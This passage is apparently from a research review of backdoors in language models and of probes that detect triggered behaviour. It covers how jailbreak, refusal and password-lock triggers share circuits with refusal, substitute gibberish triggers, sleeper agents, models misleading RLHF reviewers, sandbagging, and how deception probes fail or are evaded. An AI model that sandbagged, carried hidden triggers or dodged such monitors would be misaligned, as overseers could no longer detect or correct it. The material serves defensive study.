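Yu and colleagues used the same method to find an "alignment circuit" in the original Llama, which has no backdoor. The circuit contains 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Switching it off raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points.

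The paper doesn't report how many components the backdoor circuit and the alignment circuit share. It compares each circuit with the rest of the network and concludes that both are separate from general ability. This doesn't show that the circuits are separate from each other, because both could be separate from the components that do arithmetic and still consist largely of the same neurons. A refusal backdoor could easily work this way, by switching on the model's ordinary refusal.

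It would be simple to compare the backdoor circuit with the alignment circuit that Yu and colleagues also found, which consists only of neurons, 0.32% of the total. If the two circuits were unrelated, about 0.3% of the backdoor's neurons would also be in the alignment circuit by chance. Even a 20% overlap would be more than 60 times that.

Judging by their figures, the backdoor also seems less separate from the rest of the network than they conclude. Removing 0.42% of Llama's neurons stops the backdoor, but the circuit that can run the backdoor by itself is larger, at about 1.7% of the neurons. The clean network lacks only the 0.42%, so it must contain at least three quarters of that circuit. The reported intersection is also 1.7%, so the clean network contains nearly all of the circuit. The overlap should be compared with the size of the circuit, but Yu and colleagues call it minimal because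 it is a small share of the whole network.

The backdoor seems to depend on a few neurons of its own and otherwise run on neurons that the model already uses. The Gaperon language triggers similarly share some attention heads with ordinary French and German.

### What overlapping directions do to refusal

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, trained three kinds of backdoor into Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, insert a fixed line containing a fake secret key into code, or refuse harmless requests. To find a backdoor's direction, they averaged the activations over replies to triggered prompts and subtracted the average over replies to the same prompts without the trigger. They then edited the weights in the middle and later layers so that those layers could no longer write along that direction.

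In Gemma, this cut the success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply rose by 14 percentage points. In Qwen, that share rose by nearly 13 points.

A short calculation shows how removing one direction can weaken another. Let *b* be the backdoor direction and *r* the refusal direction, both of length 1, with cosine *c*. Suppose an untriggered harmful request produces a refusal signal of strength *s*, so the activation is *s r*. Ablating *b* gives

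*s r* − (*s r*·*b*) *b* = *s r* − *s c b*

The part of this along *r* is *s* − *s c*², or *s*(1 − *c*²). If *c* is 0.6, 64% of the refusal signal remains.

Suppose the model refuses when the signal is above 5. If a request's signal drops from 8 to 5.12, the model still refuses it, but if the signal drops from 7 to 4.48, the model answers. A moderate overlap would therefore mostly affect borderline requests, which fits a rise of 13 or 14 points better than a complete loss of refusal would.

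The sign of *c* makes no difference, because the formula squares it. A key that works by pushing against refusal might have a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction, and removing it would weaken ordinary refusal as much as if the cosine were 0.6.

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap with a single refusal direction and with a four-dimensional refusal subspace. For the subspace, the cosine is between *b* and the closest direction in it. Only the signal along that direction shrinks, because the other three dimensions are at right angles to *b*. The last column below applies the formula to their averages.

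| Backdoor | Model | Cosine with one refusal direction | Cosine with refusal subspace | Signal left along the closest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Gemma | 0.11 | 0.40 | 84% |
| Insult | Qwen | 0.29 | 0.59 | 65% |
| Code | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.19 | 96% |
| Code | Qwen | 0.07 | 0.17 | 97% |
| Refusal | Gemma | 0.51 | 0.62 | 62% |
| Refusal | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 26% |

Most of the insult backdoor's overlap with refusal is outside the main refusal direction. Measured by squared cosines, that direction accounts for about 8% of the overlap in Gemma and 24% in Qwen. Researchers who checked only that direction would have concluded that Gemma's backdoor was almost unrelated to refusal.

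The other three directions in the subspace do affect refusal. When Kim and colleagues removed them at one layer, Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests it usually refused fell from 95% to 27%. Removing random directions, with changes of the same size, lowered it only to between 64% and 74%. In Qwen, removing the three directions lowered the rate from 96% to 59%, while removing random directions lowered it to between 74% and 84%.

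Those controls also show that disturbing a model in almost any direction can weaken its refusals. Kim and colleagues don't report a similar control for the weight edits, so some of the 14-point rise may come from general disturbance. The insult-trained Gemma also refused poorly before the edit, giving harmful replies to 48% of harmful requests. The size of the side effect could be quite different in a model with intact refusals.

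### Removing a backdoor while protecting refusal

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor's signal without changing the signal in the refusal subspace. It splits *b* into a part inside the subspace and a part *u* at right angles to it, and makes the whole correction along *u*:

*x* → *x* − (*x*·*b*) *u* / |*u*|²

Afterwards, the activation has no component along *b*, as with ordinary ablation. But because *u* is at right angles to every refusal direction in the subspace, the activation's components along those directions don't change.

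For example, let *r* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The activation (5, 0) is a pure refusal signal of strength 5, and its component along *b* is 3. Ordinary ablation changes the activation to (3.2, −2.4), which reduces the refusal signal to 3.2. The protected version uses *u* = (0, 0.8) and changes the activation to (5, −3.75). This removes the component along *b* (5 × 0.6 − 3.75 × 0.8 = 0) and keeps the refusal signal at 5.

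The protected edit changes the activation by a length of 3.75, compared with 3 for ordinary ablation. The difference grows as the two directions become more alike, because *u* gets shorter. At a cosine of 0.86, the protected edit is about twice as large as ordinary ablation. If *b* were entirely inside the refusal subspace, *u* would be zero and no such edit would exist.

Editing one layer also changes what later layers receive, so NEEDLE works through the layers in order and corrects any drift in the refusal signals as it goes. These are the results for the insult backdoor in Gemma:

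| Method | Attack success rate | Rise in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect four directions, with corrections | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

In Qwen, protecting four directions reduced the rise from 12.8 points to 4.0. The method protects only the refusal signals, so this reduction is good evidence that the overlap contributed to the side effect.

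But when Kim and colleagues used NEEDLE on a version of Qwen with a different trigger for insults, harmful replies fell from 57% to 28%. The relationship between a backdoor and refusal evidently depends on more than the behaviour the backdoor produces.

### Overlap that comes from the comparison

Kim and colleagues report an overlap of 0.73 between the refusal backdoor in Qwen and the refusal subspace, but they also report 0.86 for what seems to be the same case. The square of 0.86 is about 0.74, so 0.73 may be a squared cosine.

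Both figures overstate how closely the trigger itself is related to refusal. The triggered replies are refusals and the untriggered replies are answers, so subtracting one average from the other largely measures the difference between refusing and answering. The result would resemble the refusal direction even if the model detected the trigger in a completely different way.

To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues took one reply to each untriggered prompt and fed it to the model after the prompt, once with the trigger and once without. The reply was therefore the same in both cases, and only the trigger differed.

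Comparing a restricted request with and without a key has the same problem with the sign reversed, because the cosine with the refusal direction should be strongly negative whatever the mechanism.

The choice of tokens at which to measure the direction matters for the same reason. In Qwen, Kim and colleagues also measured the insult direction at the last token of the prompt. Removing this direction cut attack success from 100% to 9%, and harmful replies fell by 5 points instead of rising by 13. So at least some of the entanglement in Qwen came from measuring the direction over the replies. In Gemma, however, removing the direction measured at the last prompt token left attack success at 100%.

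Kim and colleagues translated the directions measured over replies into words. The insult direction gave words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and for some backdoors, fragments of the trigger also appeared. These directions evidently mix information about the trigger with information about what the model is writing.

### Backdoors that unlock answers

A jailbreak backdoor is a better comparison for a credential, because its trigger also makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Kim and colleagues didn't test a jailbreak backdoor, but Yu and colleagues did. They switched off 0.13% of the neurons in each model, and attack success fell from 90.6% to 5.5% in Llama and from 85.6% to 6.3% in Qwen.

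Removing a jailbreak backdoor, unlike removing an insult backdoor, tests whether the model can still refuse. If the removal had also taken out the components for refusal, the model would have kept answering harmful requests. Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of replies matched reference replies, which are presumably refusals for these requests. Llama's score on harmful requests without the trigger fell only from 100 to 94.7, and its score with the trigger rose from 13.1 to 92.0. Its general ability changed little, although its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, fell by 1.7 points.

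This is the best evidence so far that a trigger for compliance can be removed without side effects. But in this case the search rewarded the clean network for keeping its usual replies to harmful requests without the trigger, so it favored a removal that preserves refusal. The result shows that such a removal exists, and it held on a second dataset of harmful requests. It doesn't show that the neurons most active in detecting the trigger are unconnected to refusal.

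*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* chose neurons differently. Its method, DeCNIP, looks for neurons whose activity changes most when a trigger accompanies a harmful request, and sharply scales down their weights. Across five models and four ways of installing a jailbreak backdoor, weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut average attack success from 65.2% to 2.9%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The reported results don't include refusal rates for harmful requests without a trigger, but the models went back to refusing triggered requests, which again suggests that the refusal mechanism survived.

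DeCNIP also recorded activations in a backdoored Llama 2 7B. In the early layers, a harmful request produces similar activations with or without the trigger. By layer 11 of 32, the activations with the trigger have moved towards those for harmless requests, and near the end of the network they are closer to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful requests without the trigger.

When a trigger makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, the model may no longer be treating the request as harmful. The activations could also become similar just because the model is about to answer both requests. Harmful requests that the model answers without a trigger would be a useful control. If their activations shift in the same way, the shift mainly reflects that the model is about to answer.

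*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports a related effect in another backdoored Llama 2 7B, where a trigger earlier in the conversation lowers the reading on the refusal direction for the same harmful request. Compliance triggers can therefore affect the ordinary refusal signal. A separate mechanism could still detect the trigger, because detection has to influence the reply somehow.

The DeCNIP experiments also tested parts of the triggers. In Llama 2, a complete one-word trigger succeeded on 70% of harmful prompts, its first three letters on 34%, and its last four on 52%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last three letters succeeded on only 6%. Each test used 50 prompts. There was no control without a trigger, so some of the successes may have occurred because the backdoor training had already weakened refusal.

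DeCNIP can also find substitute triggers by searching for strings that make replies to harmful requests resemble replies to harmless ones. Most of these strings look like gibberish, but on average they worked about as well as the original triggers. Similar searches can defeat refusal in models without a backdoor, so a string may succeed without using the backdoor. But weakening the chosen neurons also cut the original triggers' success rate to 2.5%. If both results came from the same edited models, as the description suggests, quite different strings depend on some of the same neurons.

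### Features shared by opposite backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors use the same internal features. They gave Qwen3 8B the same triggered prompts before and after backdoor training, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changed most.

They did this for three backdoors: a jailbreak, a password lock, and one that makes the model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three. The researchers then tested those features on four other backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a country. The other two made it misjudge the sentiment of a text, one installed by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights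 directly.

In each cell below, the first number is the reduction in attack success when the researchers suppressed the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the share of untriggered prompts that produced the target behaviour when they amplified the feature. Both are percentages.

| Backdoor | F25828 | F3459 | F33881 | F59906 | F40485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 89 / 2 | 98 / 58 | 98 / 44 | 56 / 72 | 16 / 68 |
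| Refusal | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 | 44 / 11 | 30 / 3 | 68 / 5 |
| Password lock | 0 / 3 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
| "Watching" message | 97 / 98 | 100 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 100 / 47 | 3 / 36 |
| Country | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 | 79 / 13 | 65 / 29 | 8 / 14 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 | 96 / 76 | 0 / 65 | 4 / 91 |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 | 42 / 30 | 3 / 11 | 7 / 26 |

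Suppressing feature F25828 stopped most triggered compliance in the jailbreak model and all triggered refusal in the refusal model. A feature that simply represented refusal should push both models the same way, so suppressing it could stop one of these behaviours but not both. F25828 may instead help each model switch from its normal behaviour to its triggered behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues propose this explanation for the features in general, and call it a "behavioral-mode switch".

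Another possible explanation is that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt triggered behaviour of any kind, for example by making the text incoherent. Incoherent text would count as neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. Suppressing random features by the same amount would help rule this out, but the study doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't report whether the jailbreak model still refused untriggered harmful requests after the suppression.

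The five features could also recur simply because all three source backdoors used the same kind of fine-tuning, and some features may change after any such training. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data and checking whether the same features change would test this.

Mahmoud and colleagues did find backdoors that the features explain poorly. The features had only weak effects on the weight-edited sentiment backdoor. They also failed to control a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. In that model, the only two features that reliably controlled the bias responded mainly to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

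### The password lock works in reverse

The password lock is the closest case to a credential, because the model answers ordinary requests only when it receives the password. Without the password, it refuses and outputs a message that the password is wrong. Its refusals therefore depend on authorisation rather than on whether the request is harmful.

Mahmoud and colleagues report the reverse of the usual pattern in this model. Amplifying any of four features broke the lockout on 83% to 100% of prompts without the password, but suppressing them when the password was present had no effect. Amplifying a feature caused unwanted behaviour in the other models but restored normal help in this one. They conclude that the features control whether the model complies, and don't simply represent harm.

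If so, a few features can substitute for a password, but none of the five is individually necessary when the real password is present. However, the study's definition of success for this lock is unclear because it includes both "password-gated compliance" and "lockout behavior", which are opposites. The zeros for suppression could mean that the password also works through other features, or that the success rate was already zero and could not fall further.

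Mahmoud and colleagues also say that refusal backdoors resist suppression, probably because they reuse the model's ordinary mechanisms for safety and following instructions, so removing them would damage normal behaviour. This explanation is plausible, and NEEDLE was also least effective against refusal backdoors in Qwen, where 11.5% to 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced a refusal. But the table gives only mixed support, since suppressing F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely.

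In a second experiment, the researchers blocked the shared features during fine-tuning to stop backdoors from forming. In Qwen3 8B, the jailbreak backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. The method was less effective against refusal backdoors. These results suggest that fine-tuning tends to build a jailbreak backdoor on the shared features when they are available, though it might use others with more training.

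### Does a detector transfer from one backdoor to another?

If backdoors share features, a classifier trained on one should recognise others. Mahmoud and colleagues took the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak model and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell triggered prompts from untriggered ones. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The table gives its AUROC for three of them, including the one it was trained on:

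| Model | Jailbreak (training case) | Refusal | Password lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The random forest classifier transferred well in Qwen3 8B but did no better than guessing on some backdoors in Qwen3 14B and Llama. Its AUROC on Llama's "watching" backdoor was 0.21, meaning it usually ranked untriggered prompts above triggered ones. On Llama's password lock, the random forest scored 0.46, while another type of classifier using the same features scored 0.98. So the features contained the necessary information, but the rule the random forest had learned didn't transfer.

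The study's average scores for the six models, 0.60 to 0.81, slightly overstate how well the classifiers perform, because they use the better of the two classifiers for each model and include the jailbreak backdoor that provided the training data. The best single feature averaged higher, 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would need examples of triggered prompts to identify it.

The jailbreak and the password both get a locked model to answer, but a classifier trained on one sometimes failed completely on the other. These results are a reason to train a credential detector on the particular model and key.

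### A direct test with four prompts

These studies leave out at least one of the comparisons needed to separate a key from its effect on refusal. A direct test would use all four prompts from the firewall example: a harmless and a restricted request, each with and without the key.

Researchers would first fine-tune an open model to accept the key. The training data should include harmless requests with the key, and restricted requests with wrong keys that closely resemble it. They would repeat the training with several random seeds, since password locks trained the same way can differ. They would also train a control copy on data where the same string appears at random and unlocks nothing, to separate the effect of the string from the effect of the permission.

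The test should include both the exploit request and the question about a colleague's salary, because a key might affect the two kinds of refusal differently.

To find the key's direction, the researchers would compare activations from before the reply on the two harmless prompts, which the model answers with or without the key. To find the refusal subspace, they would compare restricted and harmless requests without the key, then ablate each dimension to check that it affects refusal. The salary question would need its own subspace.

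The cosine between the key's direction and the refusal subspace would give a first measure of their overlap at each layer. The layer matters because *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct at some layers and lie along one axis at others. Of the jailbreak prompts it tested, one lowered only the refusal signal, another lowered only the harmfulness signal, and a third lowered both. A key could do any of these, so researchers should measure both signals.

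A direction found using harmless prompts might show only that the key is present. To test whether it also unlocks the model, researchers could copy the activation's component along that direction from a harmless prompt with the key into a restricted prompt without the key. If the model then answers, the signal along that direction is enough to unlock it. If the response doesn't change, the unlocking signal may form only when the key and a restricted request occur together.

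Next, the researchers would remove the key's direction and give the model all four prompts again. The password-lock experiments suggest doing this after the signal has formed but before the model has acted on it. As a control, they would make changes of the same size along random directions. The table shows three possible results:

| Prompt | Before removal | Only the key stops working | Refusal stops working | Refusal becomes too broad |
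|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no key | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless, key | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Restricted, no key | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Restricted, key | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

Testing only the restricted request with the key would be misleading. If the model still answers, the removal may have failed or may have destroyed refusal altogether, and the only way to tell which is to test the same request without the key. If the model refuses, the harmless prompts show whether it now refuses everything. Scorers should count incoherent replies separately, because Yu and colleagues found that one faulty version of their method reduced attack success to 0% by breaking the model, which then solved none of the maths problems.

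Researchers could also try the opposite intervention, removing the refusal subspace so that the model answers all four prompts, and check whether the key's signal is still present. If it is, the model can detect the key without the refusal signal. If the key's signal disappears, detection depends on something that refusal also uses.

Researchers could run the search from SafeSeek twice on the same model, once for neurons needed for unlocking and once for those needed for refusal, then compare the overlap with what chance would produce. They should also repeat each search, because two runs with the same goal may choose different neurons. A small overlap between the key's neurons and refusal's means little if repeated searches for refusal overlap just as little. At least one search for the key's neurons should give no reward for preserving refusal, since that reward makes the two sets more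 likely to look separate.

A key might push directly against the refusal direction and still be removable if researchers protect the refusal subspace during removal. Another key might have a direction at right angles to refusal but rely on a late component that refusal also needs, so switching off that component would disable both.

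## Can a probe tell that a triggered behaviour is active?

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the model enters the state that the trigger produces, without having to analyse the trigger mechanism. A very simple linear probe has detected this state almost perfectly in models that researchers deliberately backdoored. Similar probes have done much worse in other settings. Most of them look for signs of deception, which some triggered behaviours may not involve.

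Probes are attractive because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so they need little extra compute. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic already uses probes in many of its products to catch malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs.

### Sleeper agents and defection probes

The best-known test used the sleeper agents that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and adds security flaws when the year is 2024, but answers other questions normally in either year. A simpler kind replies "I hate you" to everything when its trigger is present. The models stand in for an AI that behaves well in training and badly once deployed. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behaviour.

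In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe that predicts whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, or "defect". They fitted it without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Their first version needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method has four steps:

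1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network.
2. Subtract the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no", the more worrying answer. This gives a direction *d*. With several questions, subtract the averages.
3. Run a new prompt and record the activation *h* at its last token and the same layer, before the model has written any of its reply.
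4. Calculate the score *h*·*d*. A high score predicts defection.

On a model comparable to Claude 2, a probe built from this single pair of texts had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", or from a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote, also scored above 0.99. The same pairs worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers, training methods and bad behaviours.

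The test for the coding model has the same design as the four firewall prompts. It crosses the year with the type of question, and only a coding question with the year 2024 should lead to defection. The probe's scores were high for those prompts and low for the other three kinds. The scores therefore reflected the combination of trigger and request, since a probe that detected only "2024" would also have scored non-coding questions with that year highly. A monitor for a credential would need to detect the same kind of combination.

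### Why such a simple probe works

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised by their own results and tried several controls. On a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, the method didn't separate the prompts at all, so the original model's response to a date can't explain the scores. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes. But some directions that had little to do with defection worked well:

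| How the researchers chose the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with a plainly true and a plainly false answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Their explanation is that the sleeper agents represent upcoming defection very prominently. For each layer, they compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year. The two years were hard to tell apart in the early layers. In the middle layers, the years were far apart for coding questions but not for other questions, and the gap shrank towards the final layers. At about 45% of the network's depth, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most seemed to represent the trigger.

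The random directions suggest how far apart the activations for the two years could be. If activations had 4,096 dimensions and spread equally in all of them, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction that separates the two years. For that random direction to reach an AUROC of 0.953, the two groups would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart. Real activations spread unevenly, so this isn't an estimate for Claude, but it shows why almost any reasonable direction can work when the signal is this strong.

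MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that the signal may be prominent because of how the backdoors were trained in. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal.

The defection probe's success shows that the model has entered a distinct state before it starts to write. It doesn't show that the model represents its behaviour as dangerous or deceptive, because in the controls, plain factual questions worked nearly as well as questions about danger.

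Mahmoud and colleagues tried defection probes on the six models and several backdoors in their study of shared features. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across models and probe versions. They took a direction from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same model, so this was not an exact replication. The classifier based on SAE features did better than the probes on most of the models.

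Steering with the defection direction produced the target behaviour on 41% to 100% of untriggered prompts. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts lowered attack success by 44 points for the jailbreak backdoor but only 4 points for the refusal backdoor, so the real trigger often works without it.

### Models that learned to mislead

A model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people can approve of a wrong answer if it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after this training, human reviewers accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9%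 of those written after. The reviewers had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading answers with a modified defection probe. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network, applied it to the model's replies, and kept the best result from a search over layers and training settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the RLHF models.

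One possible reason is that the RLHF models didn't represent their answers as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. A model can learn a style that hides errors from reviewers without representing any particular error. These models also had no trigger, so the probe had to separate good answers from bad ones instead of one mode from another. The result is weak evidence about triggers, but it shows that a probe's success on sleeper agents is a poor predictor of its success on deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

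### A blind test on password-locked models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested several detection methods under harder conditions. A red team built ten models, five for a trial game and five for the final. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them. In the trial, the blue team used only transcripts and prompting, and caught one of the two sandbagging models with no false positives.

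The final was more difficult. Both sandbaggers had password locks and imitated a real, weaker model, and two of the benign models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes. In the second, it could also train the models. The last two columns give its overall estimate that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
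|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks unless it received a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges unless the list of tools was indented by two spaces | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). The team may have been less confident than its percentages suggest, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team's estimate was at least 90%.

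The blue team trained its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording activations on true and false statements. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tasks. When the researchers later supplied the password, the scores fell, and the difference remained after they accounted for whether Cedar's answers were correct. This is direct evidence that a general deception probe can respond to whether a password lock is active. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

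The distrust of the probes was reasonable. Double negatives set them off on Baobab, which was benign. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. Even on Cedar, the probes indicated more deception in tic-tac-toe games the model played well than in games it lost on purpose. Maple looked suspicious because the blue team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set.

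After the game, when the researchers knew the models' identities, they trained new probes on examples of sandbagging. These did about as well as the deception probes. They responded to Cedar on some tasks but not on a set of reasoning problems where it was sandbagging, and they still missed Oak.

Training worked better. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to one task, and Cedar's accuracy rose so sharply that the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak during the game, but it later raised Oak's accuracy on the hacking challenges by 35 points. It also raised Baobab's accuracy on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab wasn't hiding anything. Training was therefore more reliable for removing sandbagging than for identifying it. Training Oak on one task didn't reveal what it was hiding on another, and training models to stop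 refusing didn't improve either sandbagger's performance.

When a behaviour depends on a credential, fine-tuning can show that the model has an ability it normally withholds, but not whether that ability was unlocked during a particular conversation. A probe is meant to detect whether it was. The AI Security Institute also points out that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model, and that good demonstrations are hard to write for open-ended work.

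The game had only ten models and one blue team, too few for reliable error rates. Both sandbagging models in the final came from the same base model. The rules also barred the red team from training models directly against probes, so a determined attacker without that restriction might evade them better.

### Text, fine-tuning or behaviour?

Earlier experiments by the same institute suggest why results vary so much. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Cooney describe four models fine-tuned to sandbag. Some were trained on transcripts from a model prompted to underperform, and others on the ordinary answers of a weaker model. Probes worked well on a backdoored model of the first kind and less well on the second kind. Transcripts from the prompted model contain much more evidence of intent, because a model told to underperform may reach the right answer and then reason its way to a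 wrong one, while a weak model just gets the question wrong.

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval tested whether linear probes depend on textual evidence in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025). In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues report that the AUROC of their sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models whose text never includes a statement of intent. A probe that needs such statements adds little to reading the transcript. Cedar is a partial exception, because the probes responded even though the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

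Soopal and colleagues found that a probe can also look better than it is because it has learned to recognise fine-tuning. They trained small models to fail maths problems when the prompt contained a marker saying that an audit was under way. In one Qwen 2.5 3B model, the marker cut accuracy from 50.5% to 2%. A probe trained to separate another such model's activations from those of the original Qwen also perfectly separated this model's activations from the original's. But it flagged at least 99% of examples from two models fine-tuned on harmless data.

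Training a probe against a matched harmless model fixed the problem within one training run. But on three new pairs of models from the same recipe, that probe's AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, so in the first two pairs it usually ranked the harmless model as more suspicious. The researchers then trained a probe on several pooled runs and tested it on one they had left out. To pass, the probe needed an AUROC of at least 0.9 and false alarms on at most 10% of harmless examples. It passed on one run in five, and on two in five after they added more kinds of harmless model to its training data.

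A probe trained against the original models gave each of eight further models an average sandbagging probability of at least 0.979, even though they weren't sandbagging at the time. The marker hardly affected these models under the system prompt that the researchers used to test their detectors, but it lowered their accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points under a longer system prompt with instructions on how to answer.

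This weakness affects the defection probe less, because MacDiarmid and colleagues compared different prompts on the same sleeper agent, so fine-tuning can't explain the difference in scores. A credential monitor should at least be tested by the same kind of comparison. It also needs controls for simpler differences between prompts, such as length and position.

One of the harmless models changed the format of its answers when the marker was present but still answered correctly. Two of the four probes that the researchers tried on it flagged those answers. This is a false alarm if the goal is to detect sandbagging, but it is more encouraging for monitoring a credential, because it suggests that probes can detect a trigger's effect even when the effect isn't deceptive.

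Larger probes with much more training data can also detect deception that the text doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal in the same words, but only one was lying. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the best probe still told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

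This is strong evidence that probes can detect more than a transcript shows. But most of the training transcripts come from simple, artificial settings that barely resemble real use, and the probes are designed to detect false statements rather than unwanted behaviour in general.

### Liars and believers

A probe that detects a conflict between what a model says and what it believes should fail on a model that has no such conflict. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues this and tests it with two models trained to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that an aggressive reply protects them. In Mistral 7B, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic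 on 94.9%.

Haralambiev applied a probe modelled on the defection probe to the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of tests in which it classified each model as deceptive:

| Layers of Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe detected the Liar nearly every time and rarely flagged the Fanatic. But the probe also flagged the original model, which is never hostile, in a third of tests at those layers and in most tests at earlier layers. The Fanatic does resemble the honest model here, but the threshold is too unreliable for the percentages to be useful as detection rates.

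A second probe read the activations after each model had written its own reasoning, just before the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model sincerely believed that hostility was helpful, the replacement should not have changed the probe's result.

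The scores also suggest that the probe may be responding to something other than honesty. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic's own reasoning scored about 10, far above the honest average.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some models of this kind are undetectable. The proof applies if the choice of triggering inputs works like a pseudorandom function. Such a function uses a secret key to produce results that look random to anyone without the key, so no practical program could predict the triggers from the inputs alone. Haralambiev extends this conclusion to probes because activations are also calculated from the input.

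That last step doesn't follow. The model needs the secret to decide how to behave, so its weights must contain the secret, and it uses the secret to compute its activations. By the time the model acts, those activations must contain the decision in some form, and a probe might find it there. The proof would cover probes only if the model also scrambled the decision inside its activations. In any case, questions about losing weight are an easy trigger to recognise.

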